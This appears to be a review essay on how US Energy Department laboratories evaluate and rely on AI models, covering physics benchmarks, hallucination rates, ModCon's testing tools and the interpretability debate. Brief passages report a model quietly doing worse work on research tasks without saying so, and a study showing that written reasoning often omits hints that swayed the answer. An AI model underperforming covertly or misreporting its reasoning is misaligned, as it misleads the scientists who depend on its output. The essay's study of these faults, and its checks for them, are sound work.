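A laboratory may have to explain a result long after producing it, when another team fails to repeat it or a regulator asks about it. A reproducibility dossier would help, and the National Academies would require one for regulatory work but not for exploratory research. They also want digital signatures that confirm which workflow produced each prediction.

Secrecy makes such records harder to keep and share. Maintaining the nuclear stockpile, for example, often means combining X-ray diffraction, electron microscopy and simulations with classified information. Public DOE datasets must pass a check for export-controlled material, and the National Academies note that they typically contain final results but omit the intermediate simulations, the classified results and much of the documentation. A model trained on them may therefore learn little about the work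 that led to each result, including failed attempts.

Sites that cannot pool their data can use federated learning. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a central computer, which combines them. The DOE's Office of Science has funded versions with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the finished model can reveal about any one record. But nobody can examine all the training data together, so a fault at one site, such as a wrong unit, is harder to find.

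The weights of a laboratory's model may also be sensitive. The Academies warn that people could misuse models trained on nuclear or power-grid data if laboratories shared them without safeguards. So a laboratory may want a company to disclose more about its model than the laboratory can disclose about its own.

### Advantages of a laboratory

People who use AI models in a laboratory are often experts in the subject they ask about. A physicist may see at once that an energy has the wrong sign, whereas someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness is much less likely to notice a mistake. This advantage can disappear when experts leave. According to the National Academies, a single scientist may hold a disproportionate share of the knowledge about one component of a weapons system. They suggest using foundation models to preserve such knowledge and train new staff, but new staff are the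 least able to tell when the model is wrong.

Laboratories can also check a model against strong theory. A predicted flow has to conserve mass, and it can be compared with the results of simulation codes built through decades of investment. No comparable theory exists for checking a cover letter written by a general-purpose model. Most importantly, laboratories have instruments for running physical experiments, which the National Academies call "the only definitive test" of whether a prediction is valid.

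Models have many of the same faults in laboratories as in general-purpose deployment. They can be confidently wrong, lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs and give misleading explanations. Research on commercial models is therefore useful to laboratories, especially now that they use those models themselves.

### Physics calculations by general-purpose models

General-purpose models can now do many of the calculations that theoretical physicists do. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao et al., 2025) found that models failed to solve most research-level problems. About twenty months later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 49 of 50 such problems, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem.

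The 50 problems came from specialists, who often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that nobody could look up or guess the new answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One required adapting a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. Another involved simulating fluid flow over a flat plate and measuring the structures that form. The models worked as agents that could write and run programs, without hints from people. Each model attempted the problems once with web search and once without.

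| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open weights) | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 (open weights) | 21 | 26 |

Several more of Astra's answers appeared wrong at first because the specialists' own solutions contained subtle errors. The specialists found these errors when they rechecked their work, and their corrected answers matched Astra's. An expert's solution is therefore not a perfect standard, even for a problem the expert wrote. If a specialist and Astra had made the same mistake, probably nobody would have noticed, because the specialists had no reason to recheck answers that matched.

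A score of 49 out of 50 on a single run is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%, so small differences in the table mean little. For example, GLM 5.3 scored lower with web search largely because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error carried through to the rest.

Laboratories should watch for models that fall back on published work when the problem differs from it. New experiments often differ from published ones in just one or two respects, and such a model will miss those differences. In the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM used published formulas that are valid only in five dimensions. In another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and used its starting values instead of the ones the question specified. It didn't make this mistake without web search.

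Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, which can be correct even when the derivation is unsound. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, also graded the steps. The five models they tested fully solved between 49% and 68% of 63 problems that asked for the derivation of a published result, and between 19% and 74% of 43 problems with altered theoretical conditions. Access to tools helped four of the five models complete more of the altered problems, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. The two benchmarks use different problems, so stricter grading may explain only part of the gap between their results.

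A physicist also has to choose which problem to work on. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, current agents are poor at switching from a problem that is too hard to a simpler one that is just as interesting, and they tend to propose new problems about details that people find dull. The team acknowledges that it cannot quantify these impressions and that other researchers' experiences may differ.

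### Guessing

A scientist also needs to know what a model does when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health, software and science. The firm, which compares AI models, calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, so it measures how often a model guesses when it should have declined to answer.

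Leading models' rates differ widely. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 shared the lowest rate, 4%. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, was available only to selected users in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

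A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. The next lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, which is a tiny model, judging by its name. A model that answers many questions correctly also does not necessarily decline to answer the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest share of correct answers, 79%, and the best net score, 67, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

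Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a bold model answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest, so it gets 12% of all questions wrong. A cautious model answers only 60% correctly but guesses on 4% of the rest, so it gets 1.6% of all questions wrong. The table gives the value of each model's answers to 100 questions, counting each correct answer as one point.

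| Cost of a wrong answer | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 68 | 58.4 |
| 2 points | 56 | 56.8 |
| 10 points | −40 | 44 |

A chemist who can check a melting point in a minute may prefer a model that answers more questions, even if it makes more mistakes. A team that would spend three days of beam time on the wrong sample if the model were wrong should prefer one that makes fewer mistakes, even though it leaves more questions unanswered. A public ranking has to apply the same penalty for wrong answers for everyone, while a laboratory can estimate how much a wrong answer would set back its own work.

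A model may also fall short for reasons other than guessing. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some research tasks without indicating this in its output. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, so they may not reveal this problem. A laboratory could check for it by mixing tasks with known answers into real projects, where the model has no obvious sign that it is being tested.

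### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many general-purpose models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can be very useful as an argument, because if a physicist checks every line of a derivation and finds no mistake, the result follows even if the model arrived at it in some other way. The text is much less reliable as an account of what caused the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are old, so these percentages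 should not be applied to current ones, but they are a good reason not to assume that written reasoning includes everything that influenced the answer.

In a laboratory, the hint might be a colleague's note naming the compound a sample should contain. A model could take the name from the note and then write a convincing paragraph about the peak positions in the diffraction pattern. A scientist can check for this by changing the name in the note but not the diffraction pattern, the same kind of swap that tests whether a multimodal model uses its inputs.

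Reading a model's reasoning is also less useful for images and spectra than for calculations. Everything needed to check a derivation can be written down, but to check a statement such as "there is a peak at 31 degrees", the scientist has to look at the diffraction pattern itself. If the model misread the pattern, sound logic in later steps won't correct the error.

### Closed weights and changing versions

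When a company keeps a model's weights private, a laboratory cannot train a probe or a sparse autoencoder on the model's representations, or alter them to see how the output changes. If the training data are also private, the laboratory cannot check whether they include its test questions. The National Academies say that such restrictions often prevent rigorous verification, validation and uncertainty quantification.

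A laboratory can still test a closed model using only its inputs and outputs. It can compare the model's answers with experiments, swap one of the inputs, or use conformal prediction to put intervals around numerical estimates. But to rely on the results, the laboratory must assume that the model in use is the one it tested.

A new version of a model can be worse at a particular task even when it is better on average. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but 14 points lower on one question-answering test because it was more likely to leave out key facts. OpenAI gave that version a new number, so a careful user knew to test it again, but users get no such warning if a company changes a model without changing its name.

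An unannounced change to the model can also invalidate a laboratory's error ranges. Suppose a laboratory has calibrated its ranges to contain the true value 90% of the time, and the model's errors follow a bell curve. If a new version's errors are 1.5 times as large and nobody recalibrates, the ranges will look the same but contain the true value only about 73% of the time.

Published hallucination rates are not a stable guide either. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement that the model's stated rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours on launch day. The figure for the previous model also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra's rate at 51% on its own test, down from 92% for the earlier model. That test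 calculates the rate only over questions the model failed to answer correctly, so a high rate on it need not contradict a low rate on another test. Even Astra's 51% and the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed many easy questions in October.

A laboratory can reduce its exposure by asking the company for a fixed version that will stay available for the length of a project. It can also run the same reference questions every week, much as operators check an instrument against a standard sample. With 100 questions and a usual score of 90, chance alone would typically move the score by up to about 3 points, so a fall to 88 could be chance, but a sudden fall to 80 would be a clear warning.

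A laboratory's best protection against a model being changed or withdrawn is to have the model produce something that works without it. If an agent writes a program to calculate a number, the laboratory can check the program, store it and run it again years later. This does not work when the model itself interprets an image or judges which of two spectra looks unusual, because there is no separate program to keep.

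Open-weight models avoid several of these problems. A laboratory can download one, keep an exact copy, examine its representations and run it on a network with no outside connection, which matters for classified work. In October 2026, however, open-weight models were considerably less capable. The two that Chandra and colleagues tested solved only about half as many physics problems as Astra. One was a "Flash" model, a name developers usually give to smaller and faster versions, so the best open model may be closer to Astra. Chandra and colleagues also expect that human feedback would considerably improve even the weakest agents.

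### Commercial and domain-specific models

In 2025, the National Academies wrote that commercial models such as GPT-5 "may underperform in accuracy-critical settings". Their examples were plasma control and reactor kinetics (how a reactor's power changes over time). The only source they cited for this was a 2022 review, which predates GPT-5.

This judgement is out of date for well-defined calculations. Chandra and colleagues' problems required accurate answers, and the best commercial models gave the right number almost every time, partly by using conventional methods. For example, Astra got the flat-plate problem right, and the expected solution was to solve the standard equations of fluid flow numerically. A general-purpose model that can write a correct solver does not need to have learned fluid dynamics from simulation data.

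The agents had up to eight hours for most problems, whereas a plasma controller has to respond reliably to noisy sensors in a small fraction of a second. One failure in 50 is an excellent result for a physicist who can check the answer, but it would be alarming in a system that acts on every answer immediately. The Academies' caution therefore still seems right for control, though more because control requires speed and guarantees than because of an inability to do the physics.

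Neither physics benchmark compares a commercial model with a domain-specific one on the same laboratory data. A comparison would need to cover cost and running time as well as accuracy. A surrogate that predicts a spectrum in milliseconds is still useful for large searches, even if an agent could calculate the same spectrum in an hour.

The Academies favour combining the two. They report that adapting open-weight commercial models with DOE data has already required fewer examples and less infrastructure than building models from scratch. A laboratory can also combine them by having a general-purpose agent plan the work and call a specialised model for the predictions. The laboratory can then inspect and validate the specialised model, and repeat the analysis with another company's agent in charge. If the numerical result changes, it depended on choices made by an agent the laboratory cannot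 inspect, and someone needs to identify those choices before publishing the result.

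## What have the laboratories put in place, and does it help scientists?

Testing a model thoroughly requires benchmarks, software to run them, experts to judge the answers and somewhere to keep the records. Few teams can build all of that for one project, so ModCon, the Department of Energy (DOE) consortium that supports model builders, is making shared tools. DOE presented the tools in April 2026, and Corley, the consortium's deputy director, gave an update in May in *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (2026).

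| Tool | What it produces | Status in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation harness | Scores, logs and lists of unusual errors | Demonstrated from start to finish |
| Leaderboard | A comparison of models on the same tasks | Running on the American Science Cloud |
| Model and agent cards | Standard descriptions of models and agents | More than 350 assembled |
| Safety agents | A dossier on a model and a report with suggested fixes | Code in a shared repository |
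| APEIRON | Warnings of drift, followed by retraining | Working, with large-scale deployment in progress |
| PRISM | Answers to questions about several kinds of data | In development |

Both presentations explain what the tools are for, and Corley reports several successful demonstrations. Neither gives figures for how many real faults the tools find or how many false alarms they raise.

### Scoring models

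The evaluation harness runs a model, or a chain of agents, on a benchmark and calculates measures such as accuracy. It also lists anomalous answers, rare cases and violations of constraints. A surrogate that creates mass from nothing in one case out of 200 may still have a low average error, but that case would appear on the list.

The results then go to a leaderboard and to subject experts. ModCon's evaluation team wants the system to act as a peer reviewer, "ultimately" with an expert involved, which suggests that regular expert review was still a goal in the spring. In *Best Practices for Scientific AI Workflows*, Britton, Cappello and colleagues (2026) treat expert time as the scarcest resource in evaluation. Generative AI wrote the first version of large parts of their draft catalogue of methods, and the team is still checking them.

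One recommendation for saving experts' time is to have them write a first set of test tasks by hand. Software then generates more tasks and checks the answers, and the experts check the software. Suppose an automatic checker passes 900 answers, and an expert finds two wrong in a random sample of 50. The best estimate is that 36 of the 900 are wrong, but with a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to about 120. Spot checks are quick, but it takes many of them to estimate the error rate precisely.

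Agents that plan research are harder to score because the outcome may arrive months later. Britton and colleagues suggest scoring intermediate steps and periodically checking that high scores on those steps still correlate with good final results.

Every benchmark on the leaderboard must come with a dataset, a reference solution and a description of the software it needs. Examples include segmentation tasks from SYNAPS-I, the X-ray and neutron imaging team, and tasks for agents from the particle accelerator team. The ranking can help a laboratory decide which models to try first, but luck usually raises the top score a little. If 20 models each have a true success rate of 80% and make unrelated errors on 100 test cases, the best of them will typically score around 87%.

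The Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data* lists independent scientific evaluation among ModCon's purposes. ModCon's evaluators are separate from most of the teams whose models they score, but one researcher is on both the evaluation team and the PRISM team, which builds models for ModCon. For models that ModCon builds itself, a test by an outside group on unseen data would be more convincing.

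### Demonstrations on supercomputers

More than 180 people attended a hackathon in April, where teams connected their software to the shared platform. In one demonstration, a researcher asked an AI agent in a single sentence to train a network on MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits. The agent wrote the program, moved the files, submitted the job to Argonne's Polaris supercomputer and wrote a report, all in under two minutes. The network's 99.3% accuracy means little because MNIST is so easy, but the demonstration showed that the parts of the platform work together.

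In another case, an agent moved a model called MATEY from Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer to Polaris and fixed six runtime errors without help. Runtime errors are the easiest to notice because the program stops. Agents did worse when a problem didn't stop the program, and Corley reports that they confused stalled jobs with running ones.

Errors in data can be even harder to notice. Britton and colleagues describe a fault in the software that the power-grid team used to load its training data. The software labelled the demand that a grid had met as the output of "slack" generators, which engineers use to balance a calculation. If the same software prepares the test data, a model can learn the wrong quantity and still get an excellent score. The team's remedies included checking every generated database automatically and giving corrected datasets their own version numbers, so that nobody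 would train on the faulty ones by accident.

### Cards

A model card states who developed a model, what data and methods they used, how they evaluated it and what its limitations are. An agent card adds which tools the agent can call and what permissions it needs. By May, ModCon had collected more than 350 of these cards on over 30 topics. Some datasets also have cards, and the Department of Energy wants one for every dataset, including small, sensitive and unpublished ones.

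ModCon is building a "discovery engine" that takes a request in ordinary language and proposes a workflow from the models and agents described on the cards. If a card overstates the range of conditions in which a model works, the engine could choose that model for a job it cannot do, and the scientist who made the request might never read the card.

Software can fill in much of a card. According to the Department of Energy's *Contribute to a FAIR, Machine-Actionable Web of Science*, teams can use a program that examines a dataset and its documentation and completes the template. The program can't recover details nobody wrote down, such as a technician replacing a detector halfway through a run. For its most important published datasets, ModCon wants people to write a longer datasheet that includes such details.

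A card also has to identify the right version of everything it mentions. Oak Ridge is developing a service called Atlas that will give permanent identifiers to unpublished data, code and models, so that a card can link a model to the exact data behind it. Atlas was not yet available to the newly funded project teams when the department described it. In May, ModCon could extract cards automatically but had not connected the extraction software to the platform's catalogue.

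Having many cards does not ensure that they are complete. When ModCon reviewed which teams were ready for much larger training runs, it repeatedly found that teams had not recorded how much computation they used or plotted how the error fell during training. Without that plot, an outsider can't tell whether developers stopped training before the model had learned all it could.

### Agents that examine a model

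ModCon's safety team is building a group of agents that examine a model and report back to its developers. A "fingerprinting" agent receives the model's source code, weights, a description of its purpose, and some sample inputs and outputs. It uses language models to turn these into a structured dossier for the other agents. One agent makes a basic estimate of the model's uncertainty. Another looks for weaknesses to exploit, and a third tries to defend against those attacks. An explainability agent helps developers understand how the model handles particular inputs.

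Developers can run the agents on a laptop or have them start automatically whenever someone changes the code. The automatic runs are the most valuable part of the design, because few teams would repeat every test by hand after each update.

The shared dossier is the weak point. If the developers intend a reactor surrogate for temperatures up to 900 degrees but the dossier lists 600, the uncertainty agent and the attacking agent may both skip the hottest conditions, and their agreement that the model is safe would be weak evidence. The explainability agent's accounts would also need testing. The simplest way to evaluate these agents would be to give them a mix of sound models and models with planted faults, then count the hits and false alarms.

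Britton and colleagues describe adversarial testing in more detail. A team generates difficult scenarios, for example by altering past cases within physical limits. It runs the model on them and compares the results with a trusted reference such as a simulator. It then ranks the failures by severity, stores each one so that others can reproduce it, and adds it to later tests or to the training data.

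Because good simulators are slow, the draft recommends screening scenarios with a quick check and simulating only those it flags. If the check flags 200 of 10,000 scenarios and each simulation takes an hour, the team needs 200 hours instead of 10,000. The team should also simulate a random sample of the scenarios that passed, since the quick check may miss some faults. Even if a sample of 100 shows no failures, the true failure rate among the scenarios that passed could be as high as 3%, or nearly 300 undetected failures.

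It is unclear how much of this the laboratories already do. Britton and colleagues still list as open questions which teams' workflows would make good examples of adversarial testing and which trusted references those workflows use.

### Drift and multimodal questions

A model that is accurate at release can become less accurate as an instrument ages or an experiment changes. ModCon's APEIRON software compares predictions with new measurements, detects when the two diverge and starts retraining the model. In the department's example, a model's predictions of pulse intensity stop matching the measurements, then match them again after retraining.

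Retraining is the right response if the physical system has changed, but not if the sensor has. Suppose a model correctly predicts 100 and a faulty detector starts to read 105. After retraining, the model will also predict 105. This removes the mismatch, which was the only sign that the detector needed repair. An operator could avoid this by measuring a reference sample before retraining the model. The team would also have to recalibrate the model's uncertainty ranges after each retraining.

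PRISM (Poly-Reasoning Integrated Scientific Multimodal Model) is meant to let scientists ask conversational questions about several kinds of data. Like other multimodal models, it will need tests with swapped and missing inputs. The department's slides describe PRISM's goal and design but include no results from such tests.

### What the laboratories' teams do and want

ModCon also surveyed how DOE researchers use AI. The team refined its questions in about ten pilot studies, sent a detailed form to about a dozen model teams, and then sent a shorter one more widely across the laboratories. By April it had 144 responses, when several laboratories were only beginning to distribute the form.

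Britton and colleagues used AI to help analyse the responses, which they grouped into recurring patterns, such as using surrogates for optimization or having an agent act with a particular user's permissions. The survey is a good way to find out what people are trying, but it can't establish which methods work best because it relies on teams' descriptions of their own projects. The label "best practices" is therefore premature for many of the patterns.

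Surrogates came first and adversarial evaluation third in the model teams' separate ranking of 13 research needs. Five teams named adversarial evaluation, the same number that named help with writing code. Four teams named data extraction and cleaning, but it came twelfth because the ranking gave priority to teams' first choices. ModCon expects data extraction and cleaning to become more important as teams gain experience.

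Neither interpretability nor uncertainty appears on the list as a separate item. This is only weak evidence that teams do not care about them, because few teams had replied and ModCon merged similar answers. PNNL, for instance, names interpretability among its aims for the power-grid model. But the teams that replied emphasized finding a model's failures more than understanding its internal workings.

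### Genesis-Science-1

DOE is also developing its own open-weight model, Genesis-Science-1, with the American company Arcee. Arcee will train the model and build the software around it (Arcee, *Genesis-Science-1*, 2026). Because the model's weights will be open, laboratories will be able to keep and run their own copies.

The plan is to train the model on reconstructions of real research projects rather than on questions with a single right answer. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives the example of a researcher who inherits an old Fortran program, a half-finished set of simulations and contradictory run logs, and must decide which result to believe and what to run next. To succeed, the model must carry such a project from plan to final report, recover when a tool fails and change course when the evidence changes.

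The system will record the prompts, tool calls, code changes, datasets, intermediate results and conclusions of every run. People will approve decisions that involve safety, security, publication or resource use. Scientific experts will judge whether the result is sound and whether the evidence is complete enough for others to reproduce it.

This record would be more useful than a chat transcript because a reviewer could see, for example, if the agent had opened only one of two conflicting run logs. The record would not explain why the agent opened that log, although researchers could at least investigate if the model's weights were open. A more practical problem is the record's length. At 30 seconds per call, a run with 1,000 tool calls would take over eight hours to review, so reviewers will need help finding the few decisions that determined the result.

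The Department of Energy (2026) invited universities, companies and laboratories to contribute training material and tests, including some that developers would keep out of training. In the first round, applications to contribute this kind of material closed on 25 August 2026, and delivery was due on 14 September. Twenty days is enough time to deliver an existing test but very little time to design a good one. The department describes the model as not yet built, so it is too early to say whether the material will be as useful as planned.

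### Effects on scientists' decisions

The Department of Energy gives Genesis Mission project teams sensible guidance on how far to rely on AI. It tells them to start with the least autonomous tool that will do the job. A coding assistant should first read the project without changing anything. It may then make one small change, which a person reviews along with the test results before allowing it to do more. An agent that has completed a demonstration still needs an owner, evidence from evaluations and a list of known limitations before it is ready for others to use.

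The guidance also warns, "Do not use model confidence or fluent prose as evidence of correctness." When there is scientific doubt, the team should pause the automation and involve its lead scientist. This advice is compatible with the laboratories' work on measuring uncertainty, because an uncertainty range that developers have checked against known answers is different from a 90% confidence figure generated by a language model. The two can be hard to tell apart, however, because they can look the same on a screen.

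Researchers at PNNL, which has built software to estimate the uncertainty of foundation models, also plan to study how people interpret the uncertainty information these models produce. According to their plan, *Yes, No, Maybe So*, it is unclear how analysts use this information or how much it affects their trust and reliance. The team intends to interview analysts who work in one high-stakes setting, show them several outputs with different statements of uncertainty, and ask how they interpret each one. Interviews are a good way to find misunderstandings, such as reading "85% confident" as a promise. However, they can't measure whether the statements lead to better decisions, and the participants will be analysts rather than laboratory scientists.

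Britton and colleagues report a measured benefit for one tool, GridMind, which runs power-grid studies from plain-language requests. When an analyst changes one input, GridMind repeats only the affected stages of a five-stage calculation. This avoids more than half of the computing in a typical session and makes follow-up studies about twice as fast as rerunning everything.

That is useful, but little of the saving requires AI. Conventional workflow software can also store results and repeat only what has changed, so rerunning everything is a weak baseline. Britton and colleagues advise teams to separate the gains from AI from those due to ordinary engineering. AI is needed to turn the analyst's request into the right sequence of calculations. They describe the next step as a user study of trust and preference, compared with the manual workflow.

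Asking users whether they trust a tool does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose scientists judge 100 model outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 82 |

In this invented example, the explanations make people more trusting and slightly more accurate, but people also accept almost twice as many wrong outputs. If every wrong output accepted wastes three days of beam time, and every right output rejected takes half a day to recheck, the total loss rises from 30 days to 44. In a study that reported only trust, or only the share of correct decisions, the explanations would have looked like an improvement.

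To measure whether uncertainty ranges and explanations help scientists judge AI outputs, a laboratory would need outputs it already knows to be right or wrong, including enough wrong ones. It would randomly assign scientists to see the answer alone, the answer with an uncertainty range, or the answer with an explanation, and record which outputs they accepted. To detect a fall from 60% to 50% in how often scientists accept wrong outputs, each group would need to make nearly 400 judgements of wrong outputs, and more if each scientist made many of them.

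Most laboratories couldn't spare that many hours of expert time for a separate experiment, but they could collect the data during normal work. They could vary what the software displays for low-risk predictions they already plan to test, and record the scientist's decision before the result comes in.

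## Must a model be interpretable, or is thorough testing enough?

Experts have limited time, so a laboratory has to decide how much interpreting a model is worth compared with testing it. Some researchers think no one should rely on an uninterpretable model when the stakes are high, while others think good evidence of reliability is enough, even if no one can follow the calculation.

### The case for readable models

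In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models people can understand instead of trying to explain ones they can't. She mainly criticizes explanations produced by a second, simpler model. If the second model matched the original perfectly, it could replace the original. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

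An explanation that correctly predicts a model's outputs may still give the wrong reasons for them. US courts use COMPAS, a secret scoring system, to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS could have produced those scores without using race. Similarly, an explanation of a materials model might refer to furnace temperature when the model used grain size, which varies with temperature.

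Rudin disputes the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful quantities. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, uses more than 130 factors, yet three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences did about equally well on data from a Florida county. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

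Finding a good short model can take a great deal of computing. One method searches for the model *f* with the lowest value of

error(*f*) + λ × size(*f*)

where the error is the share of training cases it gets wrong, the size is its number of rules, and λ is how much accuracy the developer would give up to remove one rule. If λ is 0.01, a three-rule model with 10% errors scores 0.13 and beats a ten-rule model with 6% errors, which scores 0.16. If λ is 0.005, the scores are 0.115 and 0.11, and the longer model wins.

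Rudin suggests banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version of the rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

Much laboratory data does not come as a table of meaningful quantities. A single pixel of a detector image means little by itself, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images. But scientists sometimes use a large network where a short formula would do. In 2018, researchers reported that a network with 13,451 adjustable numbers could predict where aftershocks follow a large earthquake. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for a standard physical measure. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, matched it with two adjustable numbers, then reached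 0.86 with three:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ *r* + 1.16 log₁₀ *d*))

Here *r* is the distance from the part of the fault that broke and *d* is the average slip, both in metres. For a slip of one metre, *P* is 0.71 at 10 kilometres and 0.19 at 100 kilometres. A seismologist can see immediately that aftershocks become less likely with distance, which agrees with earlier statistical work.

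The formula is easy to read, but its values are not realistic probabilities. Only 5.4% of the places where it gave a value above 0.5 had aftershocks, probably because the training data were balanced between places with and without aftershocks. Nobody could have found this fault by reading the formula alone.

### The case for reliable processes

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends the use of computer simulations that nobody can fully check. A simulation may take billions of steps, too many for a person to inspect even if she understands every equation. If justified belief required inspecting every step, scientists would be justified in believing hardly any simulation results.

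Their alternative builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In Goldman's comparison, a bad espresso machine may happen to make a good cup, but only a good cup from a reliable machine is a reason to expect another.

Scientists still need grounds for thinking that a simulation is reliable, and Durán and Formanek list four: verification and validation, agreement between different models, the past successes and failures of the techniques, and expert knowledge. They consider verification and validation strong evidence and expert knowledge weak evidence on its own. Their example of agreement is two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of whole populations. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the share of people affected differed by 5–10%. But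 both had the same starting conditions, so comparing them could not reveal an error in those conditions.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the approach from simulations to algorithms in general. The support is weaker for neural networks, most of which have no equations to verify.

A process can also be reliable for one kind of case and unreliable for another, so someone has to judge which new cases are similar enough to those already tested. The network that predicted orbits was very accurate on new solar systems, but after fine-tuning it was a poor guide to gravity. Durán and Formanek also leave open where justification ends, since every test depends on other methods that need their own support. In a laboratory, it often ends with an instrument that staff have calibrated against a standard. Scientists accept the same stopping point for measurements that involve no AI, though it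 may not satisfy a philosophical sceptic.

### Suggestions and findings

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues that whether a model must be interpretable depends on how scientists use its output. If the output only suggests an idea, which they then justify by other means, the model's opacity does no harm.

His best example is the discovery about knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to its signature, a number from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric quantities, and it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Gradients showed that three quantities mattered most. The mathematicians used these to guess a formula, then found knots that violated it. They revised the formula and proved the new version, so nobody needs to understand the network to accept the theorem.

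Duede's other example, the aftershock network, is much weaker. He credits the network with drawing attention to stress measures that geophysicists had overlooked, but Mignan and Broccardo point out that its developers had already reached an AUROC of about 0.85 with such measures in 2017.

Opacity can also cause problems during discovery. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* describes models that find patterns without labels. To say what a pattern means, a scientist may need a theory of the subject she hoped to learn about. Scientists also usually don't test the candidates a model rejects. If a model wrongly rejects every disordered compound, the compounds it selects may all turn out well, and nobody will notice that the disordered ones are missing.

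Duede is much stricter about outputs that scientists treat as findings. He thinks accuracy on held-out data falls short of the standard in most disciplines, so scientists usually need to understand how the network reached its answer. In his view, nobody has yet established another way to justify such findings. Durán and Formanek think evidence of reliability can justify them.

### Understanding a phenomenon

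In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that scientists can use a model they don't understand to understand a phenomenon, if they have good evidence that the model's patterns correspond to what happens in the world. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of counter move around a board until at least 30% of each counter's neighbours are of its own kind. The counters form separate clusters. It makes no difference whether someone runs the model on a computer or moves coins by hand. To learn why real cities are segregated, one needs evidence that people move for the same reason as the counters.

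Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- **Skin cancer.** The network classified photographs of moles. Doctors already had extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network could add to their understanding.
- **Medical records.** Deep Patient predicted 78 conditions after training on the records of about 700,000 people. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that it relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.
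- **Sexual orientation.** The network classified photographs from dating sites. Its developers treated its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it also used signs such as grooming.

The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because Sullivan did not compare models that differed in opacity. For that claim she relies on Schelling's model, which is far simpler than a neural network. She also makes an important exception for cases where people know only a model's inputs and outputs, since the model can then add little to their understanding. They need at least a general idea of how it works, and checks such as saliency maps to see whether it depends on something irrelevant, like snow in the background of wolf photographs.

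Critics object that Sullivan uses a weak sense of understanding, and that explaining why something happens requires more knowledge of the model. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2025) questions the comparison of neural networks with toy models like Schelling's. It treats networks as phenomenological models, which describe how something behaves without deriving it from a deeper theory. Many useful laws, including Kepler's, began as descriptions of this kind.

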